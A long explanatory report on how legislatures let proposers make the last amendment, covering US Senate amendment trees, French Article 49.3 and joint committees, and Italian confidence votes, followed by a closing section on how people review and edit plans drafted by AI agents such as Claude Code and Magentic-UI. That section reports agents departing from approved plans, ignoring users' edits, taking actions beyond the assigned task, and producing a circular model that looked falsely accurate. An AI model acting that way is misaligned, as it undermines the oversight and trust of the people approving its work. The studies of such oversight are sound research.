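Krehbiel's point about their rarity is therefore much stronger than it was in 1987. But the alternative, an exchange of amendments between the chambers, has a last move of its own. Each chamber gets only one chance to amend the other's amendments. In the road-budget example, the exchange might go as follows:

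1. The House passes the bill at 50.
2. The Senate amends it to 80.
3. The House amends the Senate's amendment back to 50.
4. The Senate amends it to 80 again.

The House cannot amend again, because that amendment would be in the third degree. It can accept 80 or disagree. If it disagrees, the bill may fail unless the Senate backs down or the two chambers agree to a conference. When the chambers use every amendment allowed, the one that passed the bill second makes the last offer.

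Members of that chamber can't necessarily use the last offer to protect their own amendments, because they may not be the ones who decide what it contains. In the House, the Rules Committee can write a special rule under which the vote to adopt the rule also counts as the vote to accept the Senate's changes, so members never vote on those changes separately. The decline of conferences has probably reduced committees' power to rewrite bills, but it has not given that power to the members who win votes on the floor.

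### Rejecting a French bill in order to pass it

In France, a joint committee of the two chambers settles their differences over a bill, as with the 2023 pension reform, and members can amend the committee's text only with the government's agreement. In May 2025, supporters of the Duplomb bill, a farming bill from the Senate, used the joint committee to avoid the thousands of amendments that members of the National Assembly had filed. They adopted a motion to reject their own bill, which ended the Assembly's debate before members could work through the amendments. Because the two chambers now disagreed, the bill went straight to the joint committee. The Constitutional Council had let the same maneuver stand in its 1995 ruling.

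Rejecting a bill in this way can also weaken the Assembly's position in the negotiations. Suppose the Senate has passed a road budget of 80. If the Assembly amends it to 50, the joint committee has to choose one of the two versions or find something in between. If the Assembly rejects the bill instead, the committee has only the Senate's text to work from.

In an orderly debate, the deciding member in the simple model would rather amend the bill to 50 than take her chances with the committee. But a majority may agree to this procedure when opponents have filed so many amendments that the Assembly may never reach a final vote. The deciding member's choice is then between the committee's text and the status quo of 20, so she will prefer any text below 80. Opponents who file amendments to delay a bill can therefore make it easier for its supporters to cut off everyone's amendments, including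 those that might have passed.

Opponents of a bill also face an awkward vote, because they must vote against rejecting it if they want their amendments heard.

Members can still refuse the joint committee's text, but it is hard for them to know what they would get instead. The government chooses whether to leave the status quo in place or to ask both chambers to consider the bill again and eventually let the Assembly decide alone.

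### Ministers who amend last

Shepsle and Weingast did not expect the power to change a bill after amendments have passed to matter much under cabinet government. They had Britain in mind, where the government sponsors almost all legislation. Ministers who control both chambers can choose a policy that will survive both, so they have little need to change it later. This is harder for a coalition government, because its parties compete for votes at the next election and may be tempted to support amendments against one another's ministers.

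Heller argues in *Making Policy Stick* (2001) that the right to amend a bill late in the process, when nobody else can, protects ministers in such governments. A government could threaten to resign instead, but Heller notes that this can be suicidal. With the last amendment, a minister can limit the damage from hostile amendments. She can also punish a coalition partner that broke ranks, for example by removing something it wanted from the bill.

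How much she gains depends on what happens if the chamber turns down her last amendment. In some procedures, the text that members have already amended stays in place. In others, such as a vote on a conference report, the whole bill may fail. The difference is large in the road-budget example:

| Text after members' amendments | Minister's last offer if that text stays in place | Minister's last offer if the whole bill fails |
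|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 35 | 65 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 80 |

In the middle column, the amended text replaces the status quo, so the minister gains nothing if members have settled on 50. If a hostile amendment has cut the budget to 35, which is 15 points below the members' ideal, they will accept up to 65. This fits Heller's claim that the last offer limits a minister's losses. In the last column, members' amendments make no difference.

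Italian governments can combine the last amendment with the threat to resign. The government replaces the bill with a single large amendment and makes the vote on it a question of confidence. If the chamber votes no, the government falls. Members may have spent weeks improving the bill, but they can't choose their version over the government's.

The Italian device resembles Article 49.3 in France, except that the Italian chamber votes on the text and the government has to win. In the 100-seat chamber with 48 opponents, 40 supporters and 12 abstentions, a French government would get its text under Article 49.3, while an Italian one would lose both the vote and office. The Italian device is therefore riskier than Article 49.3 for a government without a dependable majority. When the majority is dependable but its members disagree about details, the device is a good way to get rid of their amendments.

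### Closing amendments in the US Senate

Under budget reconciliation, senators can keep the Senate voting on amendments through the night. A final amendment that replaces the text could then undo changes they adopted a few hours earlier.

The Senate votes on President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025 show how senators could change a bill's text after passing amendments to it. They voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove language meant to stop states from regulating AI. They also adopted, by voice vote, an amendment by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy to make Medicaid providers check a federal list of dead people before paying benefits. Near the end of the voting, South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham offered what the Washington Examiner's *Big, beautiful vote-a-rama amendments* lists as a "perfecting substitute amendment" to an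 earlier substitute. It passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The Senate then adopted the amended substitute and passed the bill, both by the same margin.

Graham's amendment gave Republicans an opportunity to undo earlier votes, but the list of votes does not show that they used it to reverse any adopted amendment.

Senators also had more protection than members who vote on a conference report. If they had rejected Graham's amendment, the earlier substitute would still have been before them, with any amendments they had made to it. A closing amendment that only changed 50 back to 80 would fail in this situation, because a majority prefers 50. To pass, it would also have to include something that the deciding member values at more than 30 points, as successful bundles do in a French blocked vote.

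Senators could also amend the closing text. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, tried to remove new rules on food assistance for states that make many payment errors, but lost 45 to 55. But to use this protection, senators must find the changes that matter to them in a text that has just arrived.

The vice president's vote gave the bill's supporters a further advantage. Two amendments by Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, failed 50 to 50. Graham's amendment also had the support of only 50 senators, but it passed because the vice president voted for it.

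### One amendment at the end

The right to make one amendment after the proposer's last move can be worth more than the right to make unlimited amendments before it. Suppose the House in the road-budget example allows a thousand amendments to a bill but none to the report that follows. Members can vote for 50 as often as they like, and the result is still 80. If the House instead allows only one amendment, after the report comes back, the deciding member's allies propose 50 and win.

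This assumes that members use their single amendment well. If an opponent of the bill offers an unattractive amendment first, the other members lose their chance to amend. A proposer who can choose which member offers the amendment, or whose ally can offer it first, in effect keeps the last move.

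## Why legislatures keep these devices, and what happened when they limited them

Majority leaders and governments defend these devices with similar arguments. They say that opponents could use unlimited amendments to hold up a bill indefinitely, and that some members offer amendments only to wreck a bill or embarrass colleagues who have to vote on them. Many bills also rest on a bargain, which would fail if members could vote down the parts they dislike. They add that if most members objected to a device, they could get rid of it.

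Each of these claims is true of some bills, but a leader can use the device on any bill, including those where none of the claims is true.

### Amendments as a delaying tactic

The claim about delay has the best evidence, most of it from France. *Le retour de l'obstruction* (Paillot, 2023) describes members who correct commas, copy a colleague's amendment word for word or propose absurd changes to slow a bill down. The National Assembly received 137,449 amendments to an energy bill in 2006 and 20,477 to the pension reform in 2023. Nearly 17,000 of the pension amendments came from the NUPES, an alliance of left-wing parties. A member gets two and a half minutes to present an amendment, so presenting all 20,477 would take about 850 hours, or 35 days without a break, not counting replies and votes. Senators filed another 8,891 amendments to the same bill, of which 4,159 were second-degree amendments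 (Sénat, 2023).

Governments have sometimes used Article 49.3 to avoid debating such large numbers of amendments. *Restrictive Legislative Procedures and Coalition Support in France* (Godbout and Foucault, 2015) gives two examples from 2003–04, when Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin avoided debates on more than 4,600 amendments to one bill and 13,200 to another.

Delay can't explain all the other uses, though. Iordanoff (2024), in *Pour un article 49 respectueux de la représentation nationale*, lists how many sittings the Assembly held on each bill before the prime minister cut off debate. In 2015, Manuel Valls waited for 28 sittings, in which members examined more than 3,000 amendments and adopted more than 500. There was hardly any delay left to end, and Valls told Iordanoff that he used Article 49.3 only to avoid a possible defeat, because his vote count left the result in doubt. In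 October 2023, Élisabeth Borne used it on the revenue part of the budget after two sittings, before members had reached the bill's first article. She may have expected obstruction, but members had barely had a chance to obstruct. Iordanoff, a Green who wanted to abolish Article 49.3, had reason to stress such cases, but the dates are on record.

A time limit would also stop obstruction, without letting the government choose which amendments survive. Since 2009, the Assembly has been able to limit the total time for debate on a bill. Paillot reports that the number of amendments fell by almost 70% around the time of this and other reforms, from 243,154 in 2002–07 to 74,392 in 2007–12. Excluding the 137,449 amendments to the energy bill, the fall is about 30%.

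Some obstruction is also a response to the devices. Paillot quotes an earlier study that lists making the government resort to coercive procedures as one aim of obstruction. Legislative Procedure describes a similar cycle in the US Senate. Minority senators who expect a full amendment tree have little reason to help a bill reach the floor, so they filibuster the motion to take it up. This makes it harder for the leader to get bills to the floor and gives him more reason to block amendments when he does.

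In early 2015, Mitch McConnell tried an open amendment process on a bill about the Keystone oil pipeline. Madonna and Kosar report that senators filed nearly 300 amendments, and that negotiations and cloture then kept more than 80% of them from being considered. The Senate could manage the large number of amendments without a complete ban.

### Amendments meant to wreck or embarrass

In July 2014, Harry Reid blocked all amendments to a bill that would have expanded hunting and fishing on federal land. The Washington Times (2014) reports that he accused Republicans of trying to add gun provisions, including a repeal of gun control laws in Washington, D.C., "because they want to kill the bill".

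It may seem odd that an amendment could pass and then sink the bill, since both need a majority. Suppose a 100-seat chamber has three groups of members:

| Group | Members | Gun amendment | Bill without it | Bill with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the bill | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Supporters who like the amendment | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supporters who can't accept it | 35 | No | Yes | No |
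| Result | 100 | Passes, 65–35 | Passes, 60–40 | Fails, 25–75 |

The 40 opponents vote for the amendment because it will kill the bill. The 25 supporters could save the bill by voting against the amendment, but they would have to explain that vote to constituents who favor gun rights. A leader who fills the amendment tree spares them the choice, and all 60 supporters get the bill they wanted.

The same tactic also protects members from votes that pose no danger to the bill. R Street's *Historical development of the Senate’s amendment process* describes protection from "tough votes" as the least a majority gains from a full tree. Protecting members from such votes is a much weaker justification, since voters may have good reason to want those votes on record.

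It is unclear how many amendments are of this kind. Brookings' *New report on Senate procedures show increased use, need for strategy* summarizes Madonna and Kosar's data on amendments to about 500 landmark bills from 1877 to 2011. In recent years, senators offered more amendments to such bills, the minority party offered more of them, and those that reached the floor led to more roll calls. Madonna and Kosar concluded that senators now amend bills more for electoral reasons than to improve them.

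Brookings replies that the data measure the number of amendments but not what they would do. Leaders now bypass committees more often, so a senator with a serious proposal needs the floor more than she used to. Either explanation would account for the same trends.

An unrelated amendment also doesn't necessarily prevent a chamber from doing its work. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2014) answered Reid's complaints with a list of unrelated amendments that Democrats had offered to spending bills, mostly before he became leader. Although the list is partisan and selective, all but one of the amendments on it had received a floor vote.

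### Bargains that members can pick apart

A single vote can pass a compromise whose parts would each fail separately. When provisions are voted on separately, two parties may agree to support each other's, but the party whose provision comes up first can win that vote and then oppose the other provision. If the second party expects this, it won't make the deal.

John Huber argued that French governments use blocked votes and Article 49.3 largely to protect deals between parties. In *Restrictive Legislative Procedures in France and the United States* (Huber 1992), he applied theories about closed rules in the US Congress to France and tested six hypotheses. French governments used the two procedures on bills that distribute benefits and on complex bills that cut across jurisdictions, both of which often get closed rules in Congress. Use of the procedures also depended strongly on whether the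 government had a majority. Huber took this as a sign that they preserve deals between parties, much as closed rules preserve deals between individual members of Congress.

Earlier scholars had mostly thought that governments used the procedures to dominate the Assembly. Huber (1996), in *Restrictive procedures and policy conflict*, found no reliable evidence for this. He thought the claim rested on the angry speeches the procedures always provoke, and that nobody had explained why policy conflict should lead a government to use them. Huber (1996), in *Restrictive procedures and bargaining among parties*, also considered a second motive, that a government with many issues to settle may be short of time.

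This is better evidence of why governments use the procedures than of who loses by them. In a later chapter of the same book, *Institutional arrangements, political parties, and parliamentary democracy*, Huber (1996) accepted that both procedures let a minister make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer that members can do little to evade. A deal between two governing parties may still leave the rest of the chamber with a road budget of 80 when a majority would have preferred 50. The link between majority status and use of the procedures is also ambiguous, because a government without a majority has to make deals but also has the most to fear from free votes.

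Godbout and Foucault later tested whether the procedures kept coalitions together, using 1,140 roll calls from 1959 to 2012. When a government used Article 49.3, members of the governing coalition were more likely to vote with their own party. The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight legislatures where governments used the article. They had data on the blocked vote only for the first three legislatures, up to 1968. In those legislatures, party unity was lower when governments used the blocked vote, which they took as evidence against Huber's view.

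Neither result is decisive. Governments probably demand blocked votes on the bills that divide their supporters most, so unity on those bills might have been even lower without blocked votes, as Godbout and Foucault acknowledge. Unity under Article 49.3 doesn't show that members of the majority liked the text, because they could rebel only by voting to remove their own government.

Since 2022, Huber's explanation has fit France less well. Iordanoff cites the law professor Denis Baranger, who argues that prime ministers once used Article 49.3 to hold a crumbling coalition together and now use it to save governments that lack an absolute majority from defeat. Such a government may still have a deal to protect, as Lecornu did with the Socialists in 2026, but it can also impose a text without any such deal.

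### Whether the majority consents

In the US Senate, a simple majority can table a blocking amendment or overturn the precedents that protect it. Keith Krehbiel argued similarly about committees that a procedure can't block a majority for long if that majority can get around it. By this logic, an amendment tree stays full because most senators want it full.

Other scholars give more weight to parties. *Filling the Amendment Tree* (Chaturvedi 2018) cites Den Hartog and Monroe's 2011 book, which describes an adversarial Senate where the majority party has considerable strategic advantages. If they are right, a majority-party senator may help keep the tree full even when she would have voted for the amendment it blocks.

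The road-budget example shows how both views can fit the same vote. The deciding member would gain 30 points from an amendment that cuts the budget from 80 to 50. Suppose she belongs to the leader's party and would lose favors worth 40 points to her if she helped the other side open the tree. She keeps the tree full, and the budget stays at 80. A majority has accepted the device even though it would have passed the amendment. She may even gain overall across a whole Congress if full trees also protect bills she likes from amendments she doesn't.

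Chaturvedi studied who gained when Reid filled the tree. Reid's defenders said the tactic protected moderate Democrats from controversial votes, while critics said it kept them from showing voters how they differed from their leaders. Chaturvedi found no statistical relationship between Democrats' ideology and the number of amendments they filed, so moderate Democrats had not given up on proposing changes. Moderate Republicans filed fewer amendments, in protest. In the Congresses of 2011–14, the voting records of moderate Democrats became more alike. Moderate Republicans voted with the Democrats more often in every Congress in which Reid used the tactic.

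The setter model would predict the finding about Republicans. A moderate who can't amend a bill still votes for it if she prefers it to the status quo. But voting records can also change because the Senate votes on different questions. With fewer amendments on the floor, a moderate has fewer occasions to break with her party, even if she is as independent as before.

Rank-and-file members of the majority party don't always benefit from limits on amendments. According to Legislative Procedure's *Amendment Activity Under Reid and McConnell*, Republicans proposed more amendments and got more recorded votes in the minority under Reid than in the majority under McConnell. A closed floor seems to help leaders and members who fear difficult votes more than it helps members who want to change bills.

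The claim that a majority could end the device is weaker in France. The blocked vote and Article 49.3 are in the Constitution, so the Assembly can't repeal them with an ordinary law. To stop a single use of Article 49.3, opponents need an absolute majority willing to bring down the government. In March 2024, the Assembly's law committee rejected Iordanoff's proposal to abolish the article, although some members agreed that governments had abused it. The governing group objected to changing the Constitution piecemeal.

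### A pledge and a temporary rule in the Senate

On January 27, 2011, Reid and McConnell announced a deal on the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Research Service, Reid promised to fill the tree "infrequently", and McConnell promised to use his party's procedural options "with discretion". Legislative Procedure reports that Republicans were to stop routinely filibustering motions to take up bills, and that the two leaders made a similar agreement in 2013.

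Neither promise included a number, so it was hard for either side to prove a breach. The *CRS Report on Majority Leader Reid Limiting Debate* (2011), a page from Senator Coburn's office, noted another filled amendment tree that autumn. The National Law Review's later count doesn't suggest much restraint either.

Legislative Procedure attributes the failure to incentives that the deal left unchanged. A leader who blocks an unwelcome amendment gains at once, while the goodwill he loses matters only later. Brookings adds that if senators doubt the leader will keep the floor open, they offer every amendment they can at the first opportunity, which gives him a reason to close the floor again.

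In 2013, eight senators, four from each party, tried to make the exchange a rule. One of them said in the Congressional Record (2013) that they wanted to remove the threat of a filibuster on the motion to proceed while protecting the minority's right to offer amendments. The Senate adopted their approach on January 24 by 78 to 16 (U.S. Congress, *Bill Summary & Status*, 2013).

The new order let the Senate take up a bill by simple majority after four hours of debate, without cloture. In return, according to Roll Call's *Senate Filibuster Rules Changes at a Glance* (2013), the leader had to allow at least two amendments from each party. The Congressional Research Service adds that the parties would take turns and that the Senate would consider the four amendments one after another. This made it harder for the leader to fill the tree at the start, because he couldn't stack several of his own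 amendments. Even one place could have been valuable to the minority, since an amendment replacing 80 with 50 would have passed if nobody filibustered.

But the leader could choose whether to use the order. If he expected an amendment he couldn't defeat, he could still seek 60 votes for cloture on the motion to proceed and then fill the tree. The order therefore protected senators least on the bills where they most needed it. It was in force in July 2014, when Reid blocked every amendment to the hunting bill. It expired at the end of that Congress, and the Senate didn't renew it.

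### France's limit on Article 49.3

Michel Debré, the chief architect of the 1958 Constitution, acknowledged that governments might overuse Article 49.3. If they did so every month for several years, he said, they would destroy both the system and their own authority. In 2007, a committee led by former Prime Minister Édouard Balladur proposed restricting the article to state and social security budgets. The 2008 constitutional amendment adopted this restriction but also allowed governments to use the article on one other bill per session.

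Iordanoff's figures, grouped by period, show how little changed at first:

| Period | Uses of Article 49.3 | Bills affected | Did the government have a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–93 | 39 | 19 | No |
| 1993–2007 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 2007–22 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 2022 to March 2024 | 23 | 6 | No |

Governments with a majority rarely used the article before or after the reform, so it is hard to credit the limit with the quiet years that followed. After the government lost its majority in 2022, Borne used the article ten times in two months that autumn and ten times on budgets alone the next autumn. Of her 23 uses, 21 were on state or social security budgets, which the limit doesn't cover. The other two were on a planning bill for public finances.

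Up to March 2024, every prime minister had kept to the limit of one non-budget bill per session. But all the readings of a bill count as one use, so Valls could invoke the article three times on the same bill in 2015. The limit also exempts budgets, which a government without a majority has to pass every year.

Godbout and Foucault suggest that the limit renewed governments' interest in the blocked vote. The rise in blocked votes in the Assembly between 2004 and 2009 fits this. But the government of 2007–12 never used Article 49.3, even in the year before the reform, so it wasn't replacing its own use of that article with blocked votes. Ravier and colleagues found no blocked votes between 2010 and 2021, so if governments did switch devices, the change didn't last.

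### A pension reform in a financing bill

The 2023 pension reform shows more clearly how a government can choose a procedure by choosing a type of bill. Borne's government put the higher retirement age in a bill amending that year's social security budget. This let it invoke Article 49.3 without using up its allowance for one other bill, which Iordanoff thinks probably influenced the choice.

His own list of uses suggests that the government didn't need the exemption. It had not yet used Article 49.3 on any other kind of bill that session, so it could have used its allowance on an ordinary pension bill. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had used his on an earlier pension reform in February 2020, after 30 sittings. Borne's choice left the allowance available for another bill.

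The deadline probably helped the government more. Article 47-1 of the Constitution sets short limits on each chamber's first reading of a social security budget, and if Parliament hasn't decided after 50 days, the government can put the bill into effect by decree. Opponents' thousands of amendments might have delayed an ordinary bill for months, but here they helped the Assembly run out of time, and the government sent the bill to the Senate before the Assembly had voted on the whole text.

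Politicians saw this danger when they created these budgets in 1996. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-849 DC du 14 avril 2023* (2023) quotes the then justice minister, who said that governments should amend a social security budget during the year only when absolutely necessary. Patrice Gélard, who handled the proposal in the Senate, warned against including substantive measures that could go through the ordinary procedure. He said both chambers would have to decide on them under strict deadlines, which would restrict their rights in practice.

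Neither warning became a binding condition. The Conseil constitutionnel held in 2023 that the government could have put the reform in an ordinary bill but was free to choose a financing bill, and that the deadlines applied even without urgency. Because the government chose a financing bill, the Conseil struck out measures with too little effect on social security revenue, including an index and a special employment contract for older workers, but it upheld the higher retirement age.

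Borne used Article 49.3 on the joint committee's version before the Assembly could debate it. Two censure motions failed on March 20, so the bill counted as adopted, as Le Pen (2023) noted when she asked the Council to strike it down. The Assembly had voted on whether to remove the government, but never on the whole bill.

### One amendment per senator

Limits that relied on the proposer's restraint failed once restraint put the proposer at a disadvantage, as with Reid's promise and Lecornu's pledge not to use Article 49.3. The 2013 order was a formal rule, but the leader could avoid it by taking up a bill in the usual way. France's constitutional limit on Article 49.3 lasted because prime ministers can't waive it and anyone can check whether they comply, but a government can still avoid it if its proposal fits in a budget.

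In April 2026, Legislative Procedure proposed a permanent Senate rule that looks stronger than the pledge or the 2013 order. Under it, no senator could call up a second amendment until every other senator had had a chance to call one up. The majority leader would keep his right of first recognition but could no longer use it to fill the tree by himself. Thune, who offered eight amendments in a row on the GENIUS Act, would have had to stop after the first.

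*Legislative Procedure* prefers this to limiting the right of recognition. A presiding officer could ignore a rule about whom to recognize, and senators could appeal only afterward.

But the wording leaves a gap. The leader could ask seven colleagues to offer one amendment each, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a group of senators acting together can fill a tree. They wouldn't need to order roll calls first, because they would be amending one another's text. The minority leader is second in the order of recognition, so he could probably offer an amendment before they finished. The rule in Legislative Procedure is meant to prevent anyone from blocking other senators in advance, but Legislative Procedure expects later rulings to resolve any ambiguity. A simple majority can overturn those rulings, so a majority that wanted to keep the device could interpret "opportunity" narrowly.

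The majority would also have to adopt the rule. In 2013, it got a faster way to take up bills in return for allowing amendments. The 2026 proposal offers the majority a less certain benefit, which depends on whether the minority will cooperate more if it can count on being able to offer amendments.

If it worked, the rule would guarantee only a chance to offer an amendment. Opponents could still filibuster the amendment, or the majority could table it, though senators would then have to take a public position, as they did on Schumer's Epstein amendment. But the sponsor would have more bargaining power than she has now. Senators accept a 60-vote threshold partly because the leader can otherwise deny them a vote. With her amendment already pending, the sponsor of the 50-point road budget could refuse that threshold, and opponents who wanted the bill to pass would have to decide whether blocking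 her amendment was worth delaying the bill.

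## What people can change in a plan drafted by an AI system

An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions, for example by editing files, running programs or using a website. Some agents draft a plan and wait for a person to accept it before acting, which makes the agent the proposer and the person the approver. Unlike a senator, the approver can change the text without anyone else's vote, but her changes take effect only if the product lets her edit the plan and the agent follows her edits.

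### A plan in a text file

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer can put it in plan mode, in which it reads her files, runs commands to explore them and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent normally can't edit her code until she approves the plan. She can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite any part of it, or tell the agent how to revise it.

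A sample plan in Anthropic's training material, for a web page where insurance customers check their claims, lists the files to change, the order of work, the risks and the tests that will show whether the page works. A reviewer could remove a file from the list, reorder the steps or ask for another test. According to Anthropic, a log records the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it.

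A user's edits to a plan reach the agent only as text. When the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) looked into plan mode, he found that the plan was an ordinary text file with no other structure, which the agent reads back after approval and works from. Suppose the plan ends with a step that publishes the code, and the user deletes that step. The agent no longer has an instruction to publish, but it may still be able to. To rule this out, the user needs a deny rule, a separate setting that blocks a tool in every mode.

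SWE-agent, another programming agent, also gets its plan as text, in the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. In an experiment described in *From Plan to Action* (2026), researchers ran SWE-agent with four models, varied or removed the plan, and traced the runs in which the agent departed from the plan ("plan violations").

When a programmer approves a plan in Claude Code, she can also choose how closely to supervise the work that follows. She can review each edit herself or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions for her. This model is meant to block anything that goes beyond her request, but Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

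Plan mode is also optional. On three of Anthropic's subscription plans, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, so a programmer who doesn't ask for a plan may never see one. The software company Snowflake's agent also starts work immediately by default. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent in plan mode can read files and ask questions but can't change anything, and the user reviews and approves the plan before the agent writes any code.

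### A plan in steps

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype for tasks on the web and on a user's files, ties execution more closely to the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lead agent, the Orchestrator, drafts a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the helper agent that will carry it out. The user can edit any step directly, type a request for changes or ask for a new plan.

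The Orchestrator uses these edits to write an updated plan, so the final wording may not be the user's own. But she sees the new version and can keep changing it until she accepts it, which members voting on a conference report can't do. Execution starts only after she accepts.

The Orchestrator then works through the plan in order. If it decides the plan no longer works, it has to draft another one and get the user's approval. She can also pause the work, change later steps or take over the browser herself. The system needs her approval before any action the developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, another model determines whether her approval is needed.

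The Orchestrator still has wide discretion within each step. It judges whether a step is complete and whether the plan needs to change, and it interprets instructions written in ordinary language. On three of the four sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps. A user who asks for a list of recent research papers might see one step for finding them and another for putting them in a spreadsheet. She can name the website to search, but the plan may not specify which results the agent will open or when it will stop looking.

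The system may replace a plan after the user approves it. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on web puzzles without users, it drafted a new plan in 52.9% of tasks. These puzzles were hard, and the system kept trying until it solved them, so ordinary tasks probably need fewer new plans. In normal use, each new plan would give the user another chance to make changes, but also more to read.

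### How often people edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment described here. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analyzed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed an attention check, among others. Participants used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and carried out the tasks in a simulation.

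The researchers varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could correct each action before the assistant took it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Not counting changes to the wording, that is about one change for every plan they saw.

People probably edit less outside an experiment. These participants had just completed a tutorial on editing and earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Even so, one reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

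Magentic-UI's developers watched 12 people use it for an hour. Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences, and 10 changed it while the agent was working. All 12 knew that researchers were watching, and none had used the system before.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that developers rarely publish their plan files alongside their code. Many more developers probably use such files on their own computers, so public software projects can't show how often people edit plans in everyday work.

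### Whether the edits help

In He and colleagues' experiment, editing didn't reliably improve the plans. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where a 5 covered everything the task required with all the necessary details. Three of the assistant's six plans started with a 5, and three had flaws:

| Task | Assistant's plan | Plan when people could edit | Correct results: no human involvement | Correct results: people could edit the plan | Correct results: people could edit the plan and correct actions |
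|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 56% |

The fall in the average plan score was statistically significant, but the differences in average results were not. Among individual tasks, the option to edit significantly improved results only for the currency exchange and significantly worsened them only for the alarm.

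In the currency task, the user wanted two trades. The assistant's plan put both in a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step. When nobody could edit the plan, the assistant always missed a trade. Participants who could edit it could fix this by splitting the step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them ended up with a correct result. Participants couldn't return to the plan once the work had started, so anyone who noticed the missing trade then had no way to add a step.

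For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Correcting the assistant's actions helped, although most people still ended up with the wrong trip. Across the experiment, the assistant got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top score. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

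People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. For the three flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants correctly judged whether to trust the plan, depending on the task and condition. He and colleagues think the plans looked convincing because they were well organized and covered most of what the user had asked for. Better models may not solve this problem, since a flaw in a well-written plan can be even harder to spot.

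The experiment may make editing look worse than it is. Plans that start with the top score can't improve, so any mistake by a participant lowers the average. The researchers also decided what counted as a correct result, whereas Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to suit their own tastes. If a user wants a morning flight and the plan doesn't mention a time, only she can correct that. However, the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which makes editing look slightly better.

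The agent doesn't always follow an edit. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI said that it followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. One of them said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Participants could edit the plan, but when the system asked them to approve an action, they could only accept or refuse. Four of them wanted a third choice.

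Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI with another language model playing the user. On a set of research questions, the system answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written guide to each question. This suggests an approver who knows the subject can help a lot. But besides commenting on plans, the simulated user answered requests for help and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better plans.

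*AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool that adds an editing screen to agents that otherwise run in a text window. Users can change a plan or an email draft before the agent acts on it, and give a reason for the change. The tool's developers report that giving reasons brought the output closer to what users wanted and saved them from repeating themselves. The evidence comes from a few demonstration tasks and is much weaker than a controlled experiment would provide.

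### Knowing what to change

An approver has to understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model with a programming agent. The model had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a substitute for that information.

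Without intervention, the agent made up a substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. This made the model look about 90% accurate or better, but that figure was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this kind of flaw.

Only two participants recognized the circular reasoning in their own model, and both were experts in data science. People who understood their work well completed 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for those who understood less. But expertise didn't help people who weren't paying attention. One expert handed everything to the agent, ignored its intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

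Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with 20 participants from one company, can suggest explanations but not confirm them. It does suggest that a formal right to edit doesn't account for the time people need to understand a plan before they can improve it. Someone who would need most of the available time for this may reasonably accept the plan as it is, especially if her employer rewards finished work.

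Several other studies from 2026 look at approval rather than editing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve or deny 12 actions. The researchers varied how much of each action's history and consequences the volunteers saw, because an action that looks harmless by itself can complete a forbidden sequence.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares having users approve every action, letting a model decide, and having users write standing rules in advance. In preparing the study, the researchers had the model review 18 actions from a simulated day. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The actions were scripted, so an agent that adapts to the reviewer might be harder to catch.

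### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely. The provider must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. This precaution is sensible, since many participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans.

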